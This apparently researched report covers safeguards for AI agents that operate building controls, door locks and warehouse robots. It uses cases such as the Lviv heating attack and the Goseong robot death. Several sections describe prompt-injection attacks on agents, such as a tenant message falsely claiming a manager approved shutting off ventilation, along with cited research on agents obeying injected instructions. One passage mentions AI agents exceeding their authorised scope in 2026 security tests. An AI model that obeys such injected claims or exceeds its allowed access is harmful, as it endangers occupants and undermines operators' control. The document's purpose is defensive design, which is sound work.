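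An agent can have more access than its task requires. Suppose an engineer gives an agent an account for adjusting 20 office setpoints. The building management system's own screens may show that account only those 20. But if the agent's computer can also send BACnet messages directly, the agent can reach the boiler and the smoke fans too, because the controllers do not check the account's permissions.

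BACnet ranks commands by priority so that an operator's manual override can outrank a routine setting. The ranking doesn't restrict who can send commands, since a device on an unprotected network can claim a high priority. It can also mislead an agent. *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that a controller may accept a command that has no physical effect because a higher-priority one is in force. If an agent sends "off" to a fan that an operator is holding on, the fan keeps running. But the controller may store the agent's command, and the fan then stops when the operator releases the override, perhaps days later.

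### False commands to a heating network in Lviv

In January 2024, intruders used this kind of trust between devices to cut off heating in Lviv, Ukraine. No AI agent caused the failure. The attackers sent false commands to conventional controllers, probably using malware called FrostyGoop, according to *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), a report from the industrial security company Dragos.

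The attackers targeted a district energy company that heated more than 600 apartment buildings. Its controllers used Modbus, a 1979 protocol that in its basic form does not check who sends a command. The operation began late on 22 January and continued into the next day. The attackers replaced the controllers' internal software with an older version that lacked the company's monitoring functions, so operators could no longer see what the equipment was doing. They also made the controllers report inaccurate measurements. The heating system then ran incorrectly, and customers lost heat in sub-zero temperatures. Fixing the system took almost two days.

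The attackers needed only false measurements and did not try to destroy the controllers. A drifting sensor can make a healthy cooling plant run incorrectly in much the same way. A constraint filter between an AI agent and the building management system would not have helped, because the attackers' commands went straight to the controllers.

Graham and colleagues report that the company had not adequately separated its router, management servers and heating controllers from one another. The attackers may have entered through a flaw in the router nine months earlier. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has not confirmed that route and says the attackers might instead have used controllers exposed to the internet. Either way, once they could reach the controllers, nothing prevented false commands from affecting the heating.

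### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent that answers questions about a building needs permission to read its sensors but not to change its setpoints. If the software around the model gives it no tool for sending commands, a prompt injection cannot make it send one. Telling the model not to act is a much weaker safeguard. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave an email assistant a tool for sending mail but asked it only to summarise messages. It still sent a reply in about half of the cases, including when the message made no false claim of authority. A version of the model trained to resist prompt injection replied in more than 85%.

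An agent with read-only access can still be deceived, and it may pass a false report to an engineer who then makes the harmful change by hand. Read-only access also gives up the labour savings that make autonomous control attractive. One compromise is to have a read-only agent fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the room number and "too hot" or "too cold", which a second program uses to adjust setpoints. The fixed fields keep hidden instructions from reaching the second program, but a false complaint can still get through.

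A **short list of permitted commands** is a constraint filter that checks a command's type as well as its size. It might allow office setpoints between 19 and 24 °C and reject everything else, including commands that nobody thought to forbid. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) recommends such fixed checks because a language model's output varies and may include actions that cannot work.

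Permitted commands can still do damage. Setting 200 offices to 19 °C at once on a hot afternoon could overload the chillers, even though each setting is allowed, so the list of permitted commands should also limit combined changes. Writing the list takes care because the names of BACnet points do not always show whether they are sensors, commands or controls for a whole group of devices. Door locks need their own permission rules and should stay off a list written for heating. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts, and a run of refused commands may be the first sign of an attack.

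A credential that works for one task and expires after an hour is little use to a thief a week later. In Lviv, the attackers obtained user credentials on 30 November and 14 December 2023, at least 39 days before they cut off the heat. Short-lived credentials might have made the intrusion harder, but the attackers had other access to the network, and the controllers did not require credentials for Modbus commands. Expiry also does not stop a prompt injection that arrives while the agent is logged in.

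Software can label every piece of text with its source and restrict which actions that text can trigger. David C passes on the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, a tenant who isn't allowed to stop a fan can't get around that by asking an agent to do it.

This works well against orders from strangers but less well against false claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a refund and says the department head has approved it. The approval is a claim rather than an instruction, and it may be true. If the software ignores every outside claim, it also blocks genuine approvals, but if it accepts them, an attacker can make up an approval.

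Software that looks for suspicious wording does not solve this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two detectors on emails that were almost identical except for one clause claiming authority. The detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When requests arrived together, agents also let permission for one carry over to another in up to 65% of cases. Looking up the approval in a record that outsiders can't edit, such as the building's work-order system, is safer, but it takes extra work and fails if the manager gave the approval by telephone.

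**Confirmation outside the conversation.** A person approves each consequential action on a separate screen before it is carried out. Ordinary software should write the request from the actual command, naming the machine, the change and the duration, because a deceived agent might describe the action misleadingly. This prevents commands from running without anyone's knowledge, but an engineer can still approve a harmful one without thinking. That risk grows with the number of requests, so confirmation is practical only for the few commands that could do real harm.

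Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, and a way to reverse an action afterwards. They regard the countdown as a last resort because it relies on the user to notice the attack. Reversing an action can close a window that was opened, but it can't repair a burst coil.

**Separating the building network from office systems.** A firewall can block all traffic between the two networks except through one gateway, which passes only approved commands to approved controllers. An infected office computer, or an agent's own computer, then cannot send BACnet or Modbus messages directly to a boiler. This measure addresses the weakness that the Lviv attackers exploited, and it also appears in official guidance on AI in operational technology. It is useful even without an attacker, because AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in computer-security tests in 2026. That year,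 PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) described agents making headlines for unsupervised hacking.

The gateway cannot detect when an approved command is a bad idea. Separation also tends to weaken as contractors add remote connections for maintenance, so someone has to check regularly that the gateway is still the only way in.

### A tenant asks for the ventilation to be shut off

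Suppose an agent reads tenants' messages and can control an air-handling unit that serves the third, fourth and fifth floors of an office building. At two o'clock on a Tuesday, a tenant writes that contractors are sanding on the fourth floor and that the building manager has agreed to shut off the ventilation until morning. The request is plausible because ventilation can spread dust, but the manager has not agreed to it. The agent believes the message and tries to stop the fan. The table shows what would happen under each defence if it were the only one the building had. The case and its settings are invented.

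| Defence | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate read and write rights | Refuses | The agent that reads messages cannot control the fan, so it drafts a work order |
| Short list of permitted commands | Alters | The list does not allow "off" during working hours, so the fan drops to its lowest permitted speed |
| Credentials that expire | Accepts | The agent's one-hour credential is still valid |
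| Source tracking | Refuses | A tenant may request a different room temperature but may not stop a fan |
| Confirmation outside the conversation | Refuses | The duty engineer sees that the unit serves three floors and telephones the manager |
| Network separation | Accepts | The command goes through the approved gateway |

The expiring credential could make matters worse. The agent stops the fan at ten past two, and once its credential expires an hour later, it can't turn the fan back on. The command therefore needs its own expiry time, after which the building management system returns the fan to its normal schedule.

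Refusing the request outright also has a drawback, because the sanding may be real even though the approval is not. With all six defences in place, the source check could send the request to the duty engineer instead of rejecting it. The engineer could then close the dampers to the fourth floor to keep dust out of the ducts while the fan keeps running for the other two floors.

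## Doors and locks: safe exit against secure entry

When the power fails, people inside a building must be able to leave, but an intruder should not be able to walk in. Building codes settle much of the conflict between these two requirements. An owner may lock most doors against entry, but people must be able to get out through them without help. Software that manages access has to follow this rule.

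### Fail-safe and fail-secure locks

A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock stays locked. iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* (2012), a guide from a door-hardware trade website, explains that both terms usually describe the outside of the door, so a fail-secure lock can still let people out.

In a typical fail-secure lock, electricity controls only the outside handle. When the reader accepts a card, the lock receives power and the outside handle can draw back the latch. The inside handle moves the latch mechanically, so it works with or without power. Without power, a fail-secure electric strike, the part of the door frame that holds the latch, also keeps the door locked from outside, but a person inside can still draw back the latch with the handle and leave.

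A magnetic lock uses an electromagnet on the frame, rather than a latch, to hold a steel plate on the door. It releases when the power stops, so it is always fail-safe. While powered, it keeps people in as well as out, so the door needs another means of release on the inside.

Making every lock fail-safe would open the building to anyone during a power cut. It would also be wrong for some fire doors, which must stay latched to hold back flames and smoke. The US National Institutes of Health's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) states that electric strikes on fire-rated doors must be fail-secure.

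Unlocking a door is different from unlatching it, because an unlocked fire door can stay latched until someone turns the handle. Some busy doors have a motor or magnet that holds the latch back so that people can push straight through. On a fire door, the alarm should make that latch spring out. Otherwise, an agent that held latches back for a lunchtime crowd could leave the door unable to stay shut.

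### How a door releases in a fire

Suppose a magnetic lock secures the door between an office and a lobby, and a detector picks up smoke. The door has several ways to open:

1. The detector signals the fire alarm panel, which opens a switch in the lock's power supply. The magnet lets go, and the door stays unlocked until someone resets the alarm.
2. If the panel has failed, a sensor near the door detects a person approaching and releases the lock.
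3. If the sensor has failed too, the person presses a button beside the door, which cuts the power directly.
4. If the fire burns through the lock's power cable, the lock opens by itself.

*Delayed egress locking systems*, part of New York City's building rules, requires the release button to be within 5 feet (1.5 metres) of the door, cut the power to the lock "independent of other electronics", and keep the door unlocked for at least 30 seconds. *Doors in the means of egress* (Woestman, 2020) explains that the button is for when the lock's control system fails. A mechanical inside handle does the same job without electronics.

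An AI agent should not be part of this chain. Suppose the switch in the alarm panel fails to cut the power once in 10,000 alarms. If the signal must first pass through a network and an agent, and one or the other is down 0.1% of the time, the door will stay locked about 11 times in 10,000. The real figure would probably be worse, because a fire can also destroy the network. A lock that opens when its cable burns is therefore safer than one that needs a command through that cable to open.

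An agent might also decide that an alarm is false, perhaps because a message mentions an alarm test that morning. That message could be out of date or a prompt injection. The agent can still receive a copy of the alarm signal and tell staff which doors have opened. It can also be allowed to unlock exits early, since an extra way to open a door does not weaken the others. However, it must have no way to delay or cancel a door release, including by resetting the fire alarm.

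US workplace rules support this separation. One of them, *29 CFR 1910.36* (2010), prohibits any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if the device fails. An agent that had to approve the door's opening would seem to be such a device. According to J. J. Keller's *Exit strategy*, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, also objects to a "Push to Exit" button that people must press before a panic bar will work. People in a smoke-filled room may not find the button.

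### What the building and fire codes require

Two model codes cover most of the rules on door locks and safe exit in the United States. The International Code Council publishes the International Building Code (IBC), and the National Fire Protection Association publishes NFPA 101, the Life Safety Code. States and cities adopt them, often with changes, so the version that applies depends on where the building is.

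According to the International Code Council's *2021 IBC Commentary Normal Locking Arrangements* (2021), an owner can lock the outside of a door as long as people can open it from the inside without tools, keys, special knowledge or effort. This basic rule is the same for a key and a card reader. Electrical locks that also affect people leaving must meet stricter conditions. The table summarises the 2024 IBC rules that iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2026) describes. The fire alarm and sprinkler entries for sensor-released locks, and the alarm entry for stairway doors, apply only where the building has those systems.

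| Door | What must release it automatically | What a person at the door can do |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic lock with a sensor | Power loss, fire alarm or sprinklers | Approach the sensor or press the button |
| Magnetic lock with a switch in the handle or bar | Power loss | Use the handle or bar |
| Delayed exit, as in some shops | Power loss, sprinklers or automatic fire detection | Push and wait 15 seconds, or 30 with official approval |
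| Controlled exit, as on a children's ward | Power loss, sprinklers or smoke detection | Ask clinical staff to unlock it |
| Stairway door, from the stair side | Power loss or fire alarm | Turn the handle once the lock releases |
| Lift lobby with no direct exit | Power loss, or a fire alarm from anything except a manual alarm box | Call for help on a two-way link |

Locks on delayed exits, controlled exits, stairways and lift lobbies also need a remote release, for example at the fire command centre. Some psychiatric wards may omit the automatic releases for controlled exits, so patients there depend entirely on staff to let them out. An agent should have no control over those doors.

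Under the lift-lobby rule, smoke detection unlocks the lobby but pulling a manual alarm box does not, presumably because an intruder could otherwise use the box to get into a tenant's office. An access system that stored the alarm as a single "yes" or "no" would lose this distinction. The stairway rule, by contrast, weakens security. iDigHardware confirmed to an architect that it would let one tenant's staff into another tenant's floor during an alarm.

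NFPA 101 similarly requires doors to unlock in the direction of exit when the locking part of an access system loses power, according to the text quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Electric Locks Should Be Tied Into the Fire System*.

In Europe, CEN's *Building hardware* (EN 13637) covers electrically controlled exits on escape routes. A system has an element that a person operates to request release, an electrical lock, and a controller that connects the two. The tests cover fail-safe behaviour and the force needed to release a door, including when people are pressing against it. This matters because the first person to reach an exit in a panic may push on the door itself while the people behind reach for the bar.

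The European standard EN 13637 allows at most two operations to release the exit, and these may require some prior knowledge, according to the German standards body DIN (2015). US rules are stricter. Releasing devices may require no more than one motion, according to UL Solutions' *Locking Configurations, Access and Egress Control*. EN 13637 also covers optional modes that delay or deny exit. An owner may have a good reason to install one, but agents should not have access to the command that switches it on.

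### A permission table for an access agent

The codes mainly protect people who are leaving. They give much less guidance on who may enter, and a wrong decision about entry can harm people on either side of the door. The safeguards in this table are suggestions that apply the earlier sections' precautions to locks.

| Action | Who an error harms | Reversible? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting entry | Occupants and owners of property, if an intruder gets in | The permission is, but a theft or assault is not | Ordinary software checks each card against an approved list |
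| Refusing entry | A person stranded outside, or a patient whose nurse cannot reach the ward | Usually within minutes, if someone answers | A staffed help line and a local key for emergencies |
| Unlocking remotely | People and property behind the door | Relocking is easy but does not remove an intruder | A person checks the camera and confirms, and the door relocks after a few seconds |
| Locking down | People shut out near the danger, and people inside if the lock also blocks exit | The order is, but an injury during it is not | A named person gives the order, and the locks cannot block exit |
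| Changing schedules | Anyone who uses the doors, perhaps days later | Yes, once someone notices | A person reviews a list of affected doors and times, and temporary changes expire |

There is little reason to have an agent decide each entry itself. In a building that handles 5,000 entry requests a day, an agent that wrongly admits someone once in 10,000 requests would do so every two days on average. A simple program can compare card numbers with a list without interpreting anything. The agent is more useful for preparing changes to the list, for example by finding a contractor's work order and drafting a pass for one day and one floor.

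Refusing entry whenever the agent is unsure about someone is also unsafe, because it could keep a carer from a patient or leave a resident outside on a freezing night. The agent should quickly pass these cases to a person, and firefighters need a way in that doesn't depend on the agent.

Schedules need particular care because a mistake can look correct at first. If a manager asks to keep the entrance unlocked until nine this Thursday for an event, the agent might change the schedule for every Thursday. The event would go smoothly, but a week later the door would stay unlocked until nine with nobody at reception. An expiry date on the change would prevent this even if the person who approved it missed the mistake.

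### A lockdown order during a fire alarm

A school has a magnetic lock on its main entrance, classroom locks that the office can engage remotely, and stairway doors that can lock on the stair side. At 10:20, a detector in the kitchen reports smoke and the fire alarm starts. At 10:22, a caller reports an intruder in the grounds, and an agent with too much authority orders every door to lock. (The case is invented.)

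At the main entrance, the alarm has already cut the power to the magnet, so the agent's order to lock the door has no effect. People can still get out, but so can the intruder get in. The agent should tell the office that the entrance is unlocked, so that staff can guard it or lead children out another way. If the agent could reset the fire alarm, it might do so to make the lock work, which would lock in people trying to leave.

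The order is safe to carry out at the classroom doors. NFPA 101's rules for classroom locks (NFPA, 2021) require remotely engaged locks to open from inside without a key, tool or special knowledge. Staff must also be able to open the door from outside with a key or other credential. A locked classroom therefore keeps the intruder out while still letting the teacher lead the class away from smoke.

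The 2024 IBC requires the fire alarm to unlock stairway doors on the stair side so that people who meet smoke on the way down can leave the stairs at another floor. An agent that relocked the doors during the alarm could trap them. New York City allows schools to lock stairway doors on the stair side during a lockdown drill, as long as people can still enter the stairs and school staff direct the unlocking afterwards. This exception covers only drills, so it doesn't authorize an agent to relock the stairs during a real fire alarm.

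If firefighters reset the alarm at 10:40 and the lock controller has stored the 10:22 order, the main entrance will lock, perhaps with children outside and the intruder still in the grounds. A fire alarm should therefore cancel any earlier lock order for the doors it releases, and a person should decide whether to issue a new one.

An intruder could set off a fire alarm to open the entrance, but keeping the entrance locked could kill far more people if the fire is real. The classroom locks still give some protection. Whether a class should leave or stay depends on where the smoke and the intruder are. Staff need to practise that decision, and NFPA 101 requires them to drill with the classroom locks.

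### The LockState update, August 2017

In August 2017, the smart-lock company LockState sent some of its model 6000i locks an update meant for the 7000i. The mistake affected more than 500 customers, according to CE Pro's *Failed Firmware Update Takes Down 500 LockState Smart Locks* (2017). The locks could no longer receive updates over the internet, so LockState could not repair them remotely.

Threatpost's *Smart Locks Bricked by Bad Update* reports that about 200 Airbnb customers were affected. It describes the locks as unable to lock, but also reproduces a Twitter message to stranded Airbnb guests, so it is unclear how many doors were stuck open and how many were stuck shut. The locks had a physical keyhole, which helped owners who were at home more than hosts who sent guests a code.

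LockState offered repairs or replacements. Customers who wanted a new lock before returning the old one had to wait 14 to 18 days, and the company offered a free year of its online service, according to Gizmodo Australia. The failure came from conventional automation, and there is no sign that an AI agent was involved. It probably would have been prevented if each lock had checked for and refused updates meant for another model, no matter who or what sent them.

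### The Facebook outage, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command accidentally disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. Audit software, which had much the same role as a constraint filter, should have stopped the command, but a bug kept it from doing so (Facebook, 2021). The separate network that engineers would normally use in an emergency was also down, so the company had to send people to the data centres.

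They needed extra time to start work on the equipment because Facebook had designed the sites to be hard to enter. Facebook's account does not mention badges. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage*, citing the New York Times, reported that some employees could not enter buildings and that security engineers could not reach server areas. SFist's *Facebook Employee ID Badges Weren't Even Working* (2021) also mentions posts by people who said they were employees and that their badges still worked. Badges probably failed at some doors and not others, but none of these accounts gives a number or reports anyone trapped inside.

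The outage began around 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM. Engineers on site restored the network, then brought services back gradually to avoid a surge in electricity use and further crashes. Facebook concluded that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

This was another failure of conventional automation, but a building with an access agent could have the same circular problem. If the doors depend on the network and the network fails, the people who could repair it may not be able to get in. Door controllers would avoid most of this if they kept their own copy of the approved list and could read it without a server. A guarded set of mechanical keys would handle the remaining cases.

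### AI assistants and doors in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI assistant wrongly locking or unlocking a door outside a test. In the Gemini demonstration, which was a staged attack, the researchers opened shutters rather than a lock. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a guard can end a lockout in minutes and the owner has little reason to publicise it.

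In the opinion article *It's Time to Treat New York's AI Building Systems the Same*, Michaels claims that AI systems decide which doors to release in a crisis, but gives no example of one making the wrong choice. She also notes that New York City does not require inspections of AI control software in private buildings, so a vendor could change an access rule without any inspector knowing. The city's exit rules limit the harm such a change could do. On a sensor-released door that complies with them, a software update cannot disable the button that cuts the lock's power, although it could still leave the door unlocked to strangers all night.

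## Keeping warehouse robots from hitting people

Fleet management software is designed to move as many goods as possible, while a separate protective system on each robot checks the floor ahead and brakes when something is in the way, regardless of the robot's route. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition of the ISO 3691-4 safety standard for driverless trucks, uses the term "protective stop" for a safety-related stop that a protective device starts.

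The protective system has a much simpler job than the fleet manager. It needs the robot's speed and direction, and whether anything is inside a set area of floor called the detection field. It doesn't need the robot's order or destination. The fleet manager should not be able to shrink the field or release the brakes while someone is in the way. That way, a bad route causes delays and extra braking, but the robot still stops for a person.

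The fleet manager may set a speed limit of 1 m/s near a walkway, but the robot may not receive it. The protective system should therefore measure the robot's speed itself and enlarge the detection field as the robot goes faster.

### How far ahead a robot must detect a person

A robot moving at 2 m/s that needs 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 2 m/s every second takes 1.2 seconds to stop. It travels 0.4 m before the brakes act and another 1 m while braking, for a total of 1.4 m. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, which safety engineers commonly assume, covers 1.92 m in the same time. The robot must therefore detect the person at least 3.32 m away.

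For other speeds and brakes, the distance is

D = vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a)

where v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time, a its braking rate and w the person's walking speed. The table applies this to four cases, all with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds.

| Robot speed | Braking rate | Robot travels | Person travels | Detection distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1.40 m | 1.92 m | 3.32 m |
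| 1 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.45 m | 1.12 m | 1.57 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.08 m | 0.56 m | 0.64 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 m/s² | 2.40 m | 3.52 m | 5.92 m |

Halving the speed from 2 to 1 m/s cuts the distance the robot travels before stopping by about two-thirds, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The total distance falls by a little over half, since the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. The last row shows how a heavy load or a dusty floor might increase the distance. If engineers set the field for an empty robot on a clean floor, it will be far too short under those conditions.

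These distances leave out scanner error and the length of a person's arm. A scanner near the floor detects legs, so engineers commonly add 0.85 m or more for a hand reaching ahead of the legs. With another 0.1 m for scanner error, the distance in the first case rises to about 4.3 m.

Robots have to slow down before blind corners, even when the aisle looks empty, because a long detection field does not help there. If someone can step out from behind a rack 1 m ahead and keep walking towards the robot, the formula gives a top speed of about 0.6 m/s, before any allowances.

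### Reserved floor, fences and access requests

Many fleet managers prevent collisions between robots by reserving each stretch of floor for one robot at a time. A second robot waits until the first has left. The VDA format supports this by letting routes be released stretch by stretch. If a robot misjudges its position by one aisle, it may drive across floor reserved for another robot. The robots' own sensors then have to prevent a crash like the one that started a fire at a warehouse in Erith, London, in 2021. Even when reservation works, it does little to protect pedestrians, because they don't reserve floor and the fleet manager usually doesn't know where they are.

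A fence separates people from robots more reliably. ISO defines a confined zone as an enclosed space meant to keep everyone out, and a restricted zone as one meant to keep out unauthorised people. An interlock on the gate stops the robots when someone opens it. The fence fails when people can get in another way. *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), from the Western Australian regulator WorkSafe WA, describes the death of a machine operator at a fertiliser factory. He entered a fenced area while a robot that stacked goods on pallets still had power, and accidentally set off a light sensor. The robot's arm moved and trapped him against steel rollers. Someone had added an unguarded gate to the fence after the robot went into service, and a gap let people squeeze through without triggering any safety device. The robot was conventional automation, and the alert does not mention AI.

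Workers sometimes have to enter a robot zone, for example to pick up a fallen box. An access request for aisle 7 might work like this:

1. The worker requests the aisle at a panel beside the gate.
2. The fleet manager stops reserving floor in aisle 7 and sends its robots elsewhere.
3. A separate safety controller checks with its own sensors that the aisle is empty, then blocks robots from entering.
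4. The controller unlocks the gate and releases a key, which the worker carries inside. No robot can enter while the key is out.
5. The worker leaves, returns the key and presses a restart button at a point with a clear view of the aisle.

Without the third step, the worker's safety depends on the fleet manager's map. A robot that has lost its radio link may still be driving down the aisle when the map shows it somewhere else, so the worker would enter an aisle listed as clear with only the robot's scanner for protection. Sharing a key is also dangerous, because one person may return it while the other is still inside.

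### Tags, scanners and stop buttons

Some warehouses give staff a vest or badge with a radio tag, and robots slow down or change route when a tag is near. Unlike a scanner, a tag can reveal someone behind a rack. But if its battery dies, a steel rack blocks the signal, or a visitor has no tag, the aisle appears empty and the robots keep their normal speed. Robots should therefore use tags only as an extra reason to slow down, and must never shorten a scanner's detection field because they detect no tag nearby. A gate that opens only for a working tag would keep out people whose tag is dead or missing, though a rack could still block the signal inside.

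A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane near the floor and measures the distance to objects. Many robots slow down when the scanner detects something in an outer field and stop when it detects something in an inner one. ISO calls this kind of non-contact equipment a virtual bumper.

Scanners can usually detect some of their own faults, such as a dirty window. The robot then stops, which delays work but protects people. A more dangerous failure occurs when a working scanner misses someone because no part of their body crosses the plane it scans. A worker lying across a low shelf might have their head in the robot's path and their legs out of the beam. A load that sticks out above the scanner can also hit a person before the beam reaches their legs. Cameras with a learned model can help by checking a taller space. Because their failure rate is hard to prove, they should be able to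 stop a robot but not override a stop triggered by the scanner.

If the scanner misses someone, the last automatic protection may be a bumper, a pressure-sensitive strip that triggers a stop on contact. The robot in the example travels another 8 cm after contact at 0.3 m/s and 1.4 m at 2 m/s, so a strip alone protects people only from slow robots.

An emergency stop is a button that someone has to press. If a bystander takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, a robot at 2 m/s covers 3.4 m before stopping. The person in danger may not be able to reach a button, and a wireless stop command can get lost. A safer design works like a watchdog timer: the robots stop when they no longer receive a regular signal that permits movement. However, a radio fault can then stop every robot on the floor.

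### What ISO 3691-4, R15.08 and ISO 10218 require

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, including the mobile robots that carry shelves and pallets. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020* (2021), a German testing company's guide to the previous edition, lists 27 safety functions and gives a minimum performance level for each one it grades. The levels run from a to e and indicate how reliably the electronics must work. Detecting people and controlling the brakes require level d, while controlling the parking brake requires only level b.

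Level d allows a safety function between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. At the worst rate allowed, a fleet of 500 robots running day and night would have a dangerous failure in that function about every 12 weeks. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because an injury requires a person to be in the robot's path before someone notices the fault. A large fleet still needs regular tests, even though level d sounds very safe for one robot.

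TÜV Rheinland notes that the 2020 edition sets no performance level for steering. The detection field has to match the direction of travel, so a steering fault could take a robot onto floor that its scanner is not checking.

The older European standard, EN 1525, required a robot's detection system to send a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the robot. ISO 3691-4 requires the robot to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, so the maker has to test the brakes as well as the sensor. But according to TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition does not cover people who approach the robot or step sideways into its path. The example robot needs 1.4 m to stop, so with a detection field of 1.5 m it would pass a test with a stationary person. If someone walked towards it at 1.6 m/s, it would still be moving at about 1.5 m/s when they collided. The 2023 edition does not list approaching people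 among its exclusions, but a buyer should still ask whether the maker tested with approaching people or only stationary ones.

The standard also limits a robot's speed based on its surroundings and whether detection is on. A robot may need to turn off detection near a conveyor, which would otherwise count as an obstacle. In one case that TÜV Rheinland reproduces, a robot with more than half a metre of clearance around it may travel at its full rated speed with detection on, but no faster than 0.3 m/s with it off. The area also needs floor markings or extra warnings when detection is off.

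R15.08 is an American standard for industrial mobile robots. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers how an integrator fits robots into a particular site. It distinguishes plain vehicles, vehicles with attachments such as a conveyor, and vehicles with an arm. The combination of vehicle and arm needs its own risk assessment, because the vehicle may stop half a metre short of a person while its arm is still swinging out 80 cm.

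ISO 10218 covers industrial robot arms and the workplaces around them. The 2025 revision gives more detailed reliability requirements for safety functions and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. It also includes rules for people and robots sharing a space, which used to be in a separate document. One method keeps a minimum distance between person and arm, using much the same calculation as for a mobile robot. Another allows contact but limits its force and pressure. The assessment has to include the tool and the load, since an arm that is harmless when empty may be dangerous when holding a sheet of metal.

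### When a learned model plans the routes

ISO lists traffic control as a possible component of a driverless truck system, so the fleet manager's software matters for safety too. If people in an aisle depend on that software to keep robots out, the site needs evidence that it does so reliably. Replacing the route planner with a learned model may invalidate the site's existing evidence.

Amazon's *DeepFleet* models describe each robot by its position, heading, goal and whether it is carrying something. They also include information about the floor, such as where robots charge or store shelves, but they don't represent people. The model that predicted positions best uses data on the 30 nearest robots to predict one robot's next action. It was trained on about five million robot-hours of recorded movement. A person who blocked an aisle would appear in those records only as robots that slowed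 down or waited.

The weakest of the four models, which treats the floor as an image, predicted that robots would jump large distances from one second to the next. Its congestion estimates were off by 187% on average. Such errors are harmless in a forecast, but they show why ordinary software should check a learned plan before any robot follows it.

*DeepFleet* also reviews route planners that use a learned model to guide a hand-designed search. Two groups independently proposed this approach in 2024, and several later planners, including LaGAT, use it. The learned model suggests promising moves, and the search finds compatible routes. This seems a better basis for safety than a learned model alone, because the search can reject a plan that puts two robots in the same place.

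The table shows how some common safety claims hold up when a learned planner takes over.

| Claim about the old system | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| A robot stops before touching a person standing in its path | Yes, if the robot's scanner, brakes, speed limit and load are unchanged |
| Two robots never hold the same stretch of floor | Only if separate software still grants the reservations |
| Robots stay out of an aisle while someone is working there | Only if a safety controller enforces the closure |
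| Every robot eventually reaches its destination | Not without new evidence, because a proof for the old search method may not apply |
| Robots and people rarely meet | No, because that depended on the old routes |

A learned planner can raise the risk of a collision by sending robots past people more often, even if nobody changes the scanners or brakes. Suppose the protective system fails to respond in one of every 100,000 meetings between a robot and a person. With 200 meetings a day, the system fails about once every 500 days. If the planner finds a shortcut across a busy walkway and raises the number of meetings to 1,000 a day, the system fails about once every 100 days.

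A learned planner could also reduce how often robots and people meet, particularly if its training penalises the delay each time a robot stops for someone. *DeepFleet* provides no evidence either way, because its models predicted robots' movements and did not direct them. A site can find out by counting protective stops at each crossing before and after it starts using the planner. A sharp rise should worry the operator even if the warehouse is moving more goods.

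### The death in Goseong, November 2023

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man at a plant that packed vegetables for export in Goseong, South Korea. He was in his 40s and worked for a company that installs such robots. The robot, a fixed arm that moved boxes of peppers onto pallets, seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries.

He was checking the robot's sensor before a test run. The run had been due on 6 November, but sensor problems had delayed it by two days, according to The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death*. An official from the complex that owned the plant told reporters that the tests followed a workflow change to make the robot more efficient, TechInformed reported.

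An industrial robot that killed a South Korean worker was probably set off by the box he was carrying, which its sensors could detect. In the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, Kang Jin-gi, who led investigations at the local police station, said it was not an advanced robot that used AI. An unnamed officer said security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, and rejected the idea that the robot had confused a person with a box. Early reports, published shortly before the police gave this account, had blamed such confusion. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, said the machine had apparently failed to distinguish the man from the boxes.

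The two accounts are closer than they sound. If the sensor detected the box, the machine responded to the signal it was built for and had no means of recognising the man holding it. Better recognition might have saved him, but he was in danger because he was within reach of a live robot. The police thought "human error" more likely than a fault in the machine, but that explanation is also incomplete. Someone testing a box sensor would naturally carry a box, and a safe procedure would have allowed for it.

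When these reports came out, police were still investigating whether the machine was defective or unsafely designed. No later official finding on the cause appears to be public. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, lists AI as the main cause of the death, but if the police account is right, it should be classed as a failure of conventional automation.

### Cutting the power before anyone goes in

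Isolation, also known as lockout, should have separated the man from the robot. Before going in, a worker turns off the power to the moving parts, puts a personal padlock on the switch and keeps the key. As a backup, an interlocked gate stops the arm if someone forgets. Press accounts do not make clear which of these protections the Goseong plant had or whether anyone used them.

Sensors need power during testing, so they should have a separate supply from the motors. A technician can then lock off the motors and hold a box in front of a sensor while a colleague outside reads the display. If the arm has to move during the test, the technician can use a manual mode that limits it to 250 mm/s and requires them to hold a switch at its middle position. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it harder in panic stops the arm.

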